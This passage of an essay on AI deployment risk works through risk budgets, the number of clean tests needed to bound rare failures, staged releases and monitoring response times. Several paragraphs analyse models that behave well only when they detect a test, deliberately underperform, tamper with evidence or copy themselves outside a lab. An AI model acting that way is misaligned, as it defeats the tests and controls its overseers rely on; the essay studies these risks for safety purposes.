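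Setting the cap also requires a judgement about how bad extinction is. Anyone who turns down a benefit of 1 because of a 0.05% risk is acting as if extinction were at least 2,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. Choosing a 1% total instead of 0.1% is the same kind of judgement, but it is made once for the whole series, which has the practical advantage that a developer under commercial pressure can't revise it for each release. But the cap doesn't specify what to do when the budget runs out. If the developer starts a new one, the risk becomes constant again and the total has no limit.

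### Three million clean tests

All three rules need an estimate of the risk. Testing can supply one only if the risk is fairly large. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To support the claim that p is below one in a million with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is exactly one in a million:

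n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million

A system with a one-in-a-million failure rate would therefore have a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. In general, the number of clean trials needed is about three divided by the risk. If one trial fails, the total needed in this example rises to about 4.7 million.

The 0.05% limit applies to a whole deployment, so testing it takes 5,990 clean trials, each lasting a full deployment. A fleet of agents that takes ten million actions a day takes 3.65 billion in a year. To keep the fleet's risk for the year below 0.05%, the risk per action must be below about 1 in 7 trillion. Testing that would take 22 trillion clean actions, or about 6,000 years of the fleet's normal work.

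Aviation has the same problem, because flying a new airliner for three billion hours before certifying it is impractical. Engineers instead combine evidence about its parts. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails independently 1% of the time, the combined risk is one in a million. Supporting the 1% figure takes only 299 trials of each safeguard without a failure. But the combined estimate depends on the safeguards failing independently. If a single flaw defeats all three in one case out of 1,000, the true risk is about 1,000 times as high. Aviation regulators don't accept a calculated failure rate for software mistakes. They require stricter development and checking where a mistake could do more harm.

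AI models are harder still to divide into parts with known failure rates. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

An argument for safety can also be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake and the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then

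0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

This is eleven times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Further work on the original calculation would barely reduce it. Finding the mistake, or adding a safeguard that doesn't rely on the same reasoning, would reduce it much more.

Testing fails in a different way if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose that before testing, a developer gives a new model an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of being visibly dangerous and a 10% chance of being dangerous but well behaved whenever it detects a test. Three million clean tests practically rule out visible danger. This raises the chance that the model is safe to about 89%, but it also raises the chance of hidden danger from 10% to about 11%. More tests can't lower that figure, because both remaining kinds of model pass every time.

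If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI plans either to find tests that overcome this or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities. That is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about capabilities, but it doesn't show how the model will choose to use them. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep meeting its own standard for misaligned systems, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It adds that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, so developers would have to consider whether the systems had tampered with the evidence.

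### Releasing in stages

If developers can't measure a small risk in advance, they can at least expose fewer people while they learn. A staged release is the closest they can come to staking less than everything, like a gambler who bets a fraction of the Kelly stake. Google DeepMind notes that small, private deployments may be much less risky than large public ones, and the company may let a few trusted testers use a model before the full assessment is complete.

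How well staging works depends on whether the harm stays within the stage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that the flaw would give each customer a 1 in 10,000 chance per week of an incident that ruins only that customer. If the model is flawed, a release to a million customers would ruin about 100 of them in the first week. A trial with 10,000 customers would ruin about one a week, and the developer would have a 98% chance of seeing an incident within four weeks. Staging works like a smaller bet in this case because the flaw can harm only the customers in the trial.

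Now suppose that the incidents are only warnings, but that one event that destroys civilisation occurs for every 100 warnings. The developer either releases the model to everyone immediately or starts with 10,000 customers and expands after eight weeks without a warning. In either case, it shuts the model down a week after the first warning.

| If the model is flawed | Chance of catastrophe, full release | Chance of catastrophe, staged release |
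|---|---|---|
| Developer notices every warning | 64% | 2% |
| Developer notices one warning in ten | 67% | 33% |
| The model gives no warnings | Practically certain | Practically certain |

With a 1% chance of a flaw, the staged release in the first row has a total risk of 0.02%, which is within the 0.05% limit. The full release has a total risk of 0.64%, far above the limit. If the developer misses nine warnings in ten, even the staged release exceeds the limit, with a total risk of 0.33%.

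In this case, a smaller stage helps because events happen more slowly, which gives the developer time to act. It doesn't reduce what is at stake, and the first event has a 1 in 101 chance of being the catastrophe rather than a warning whether the model has 10,000 customers or a million. Reacting faster can help just as much. A developer that noticed every warning and could shut down the full release within an hour would face a 1.6% chance of catastrophe if the model were flawed, slightly less than with the staged release and its week's delay.

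OpenAI is trying to react about that quickly in its own research. It says its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Reacting quickly helps only with harm that stops when the model stops. If the model has already helped someone release a contagious virus, or has copied itself to computers outside the company, shutting down the original comes too late.

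The same limitation applies before the first customer gets access. OpenAI introduced many of these controls after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. If a model could escape from a laboratory, internal testing is already a deployment and should count against the budget. At the other extreme, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't return to an earlier stage because it can't recall the copies.
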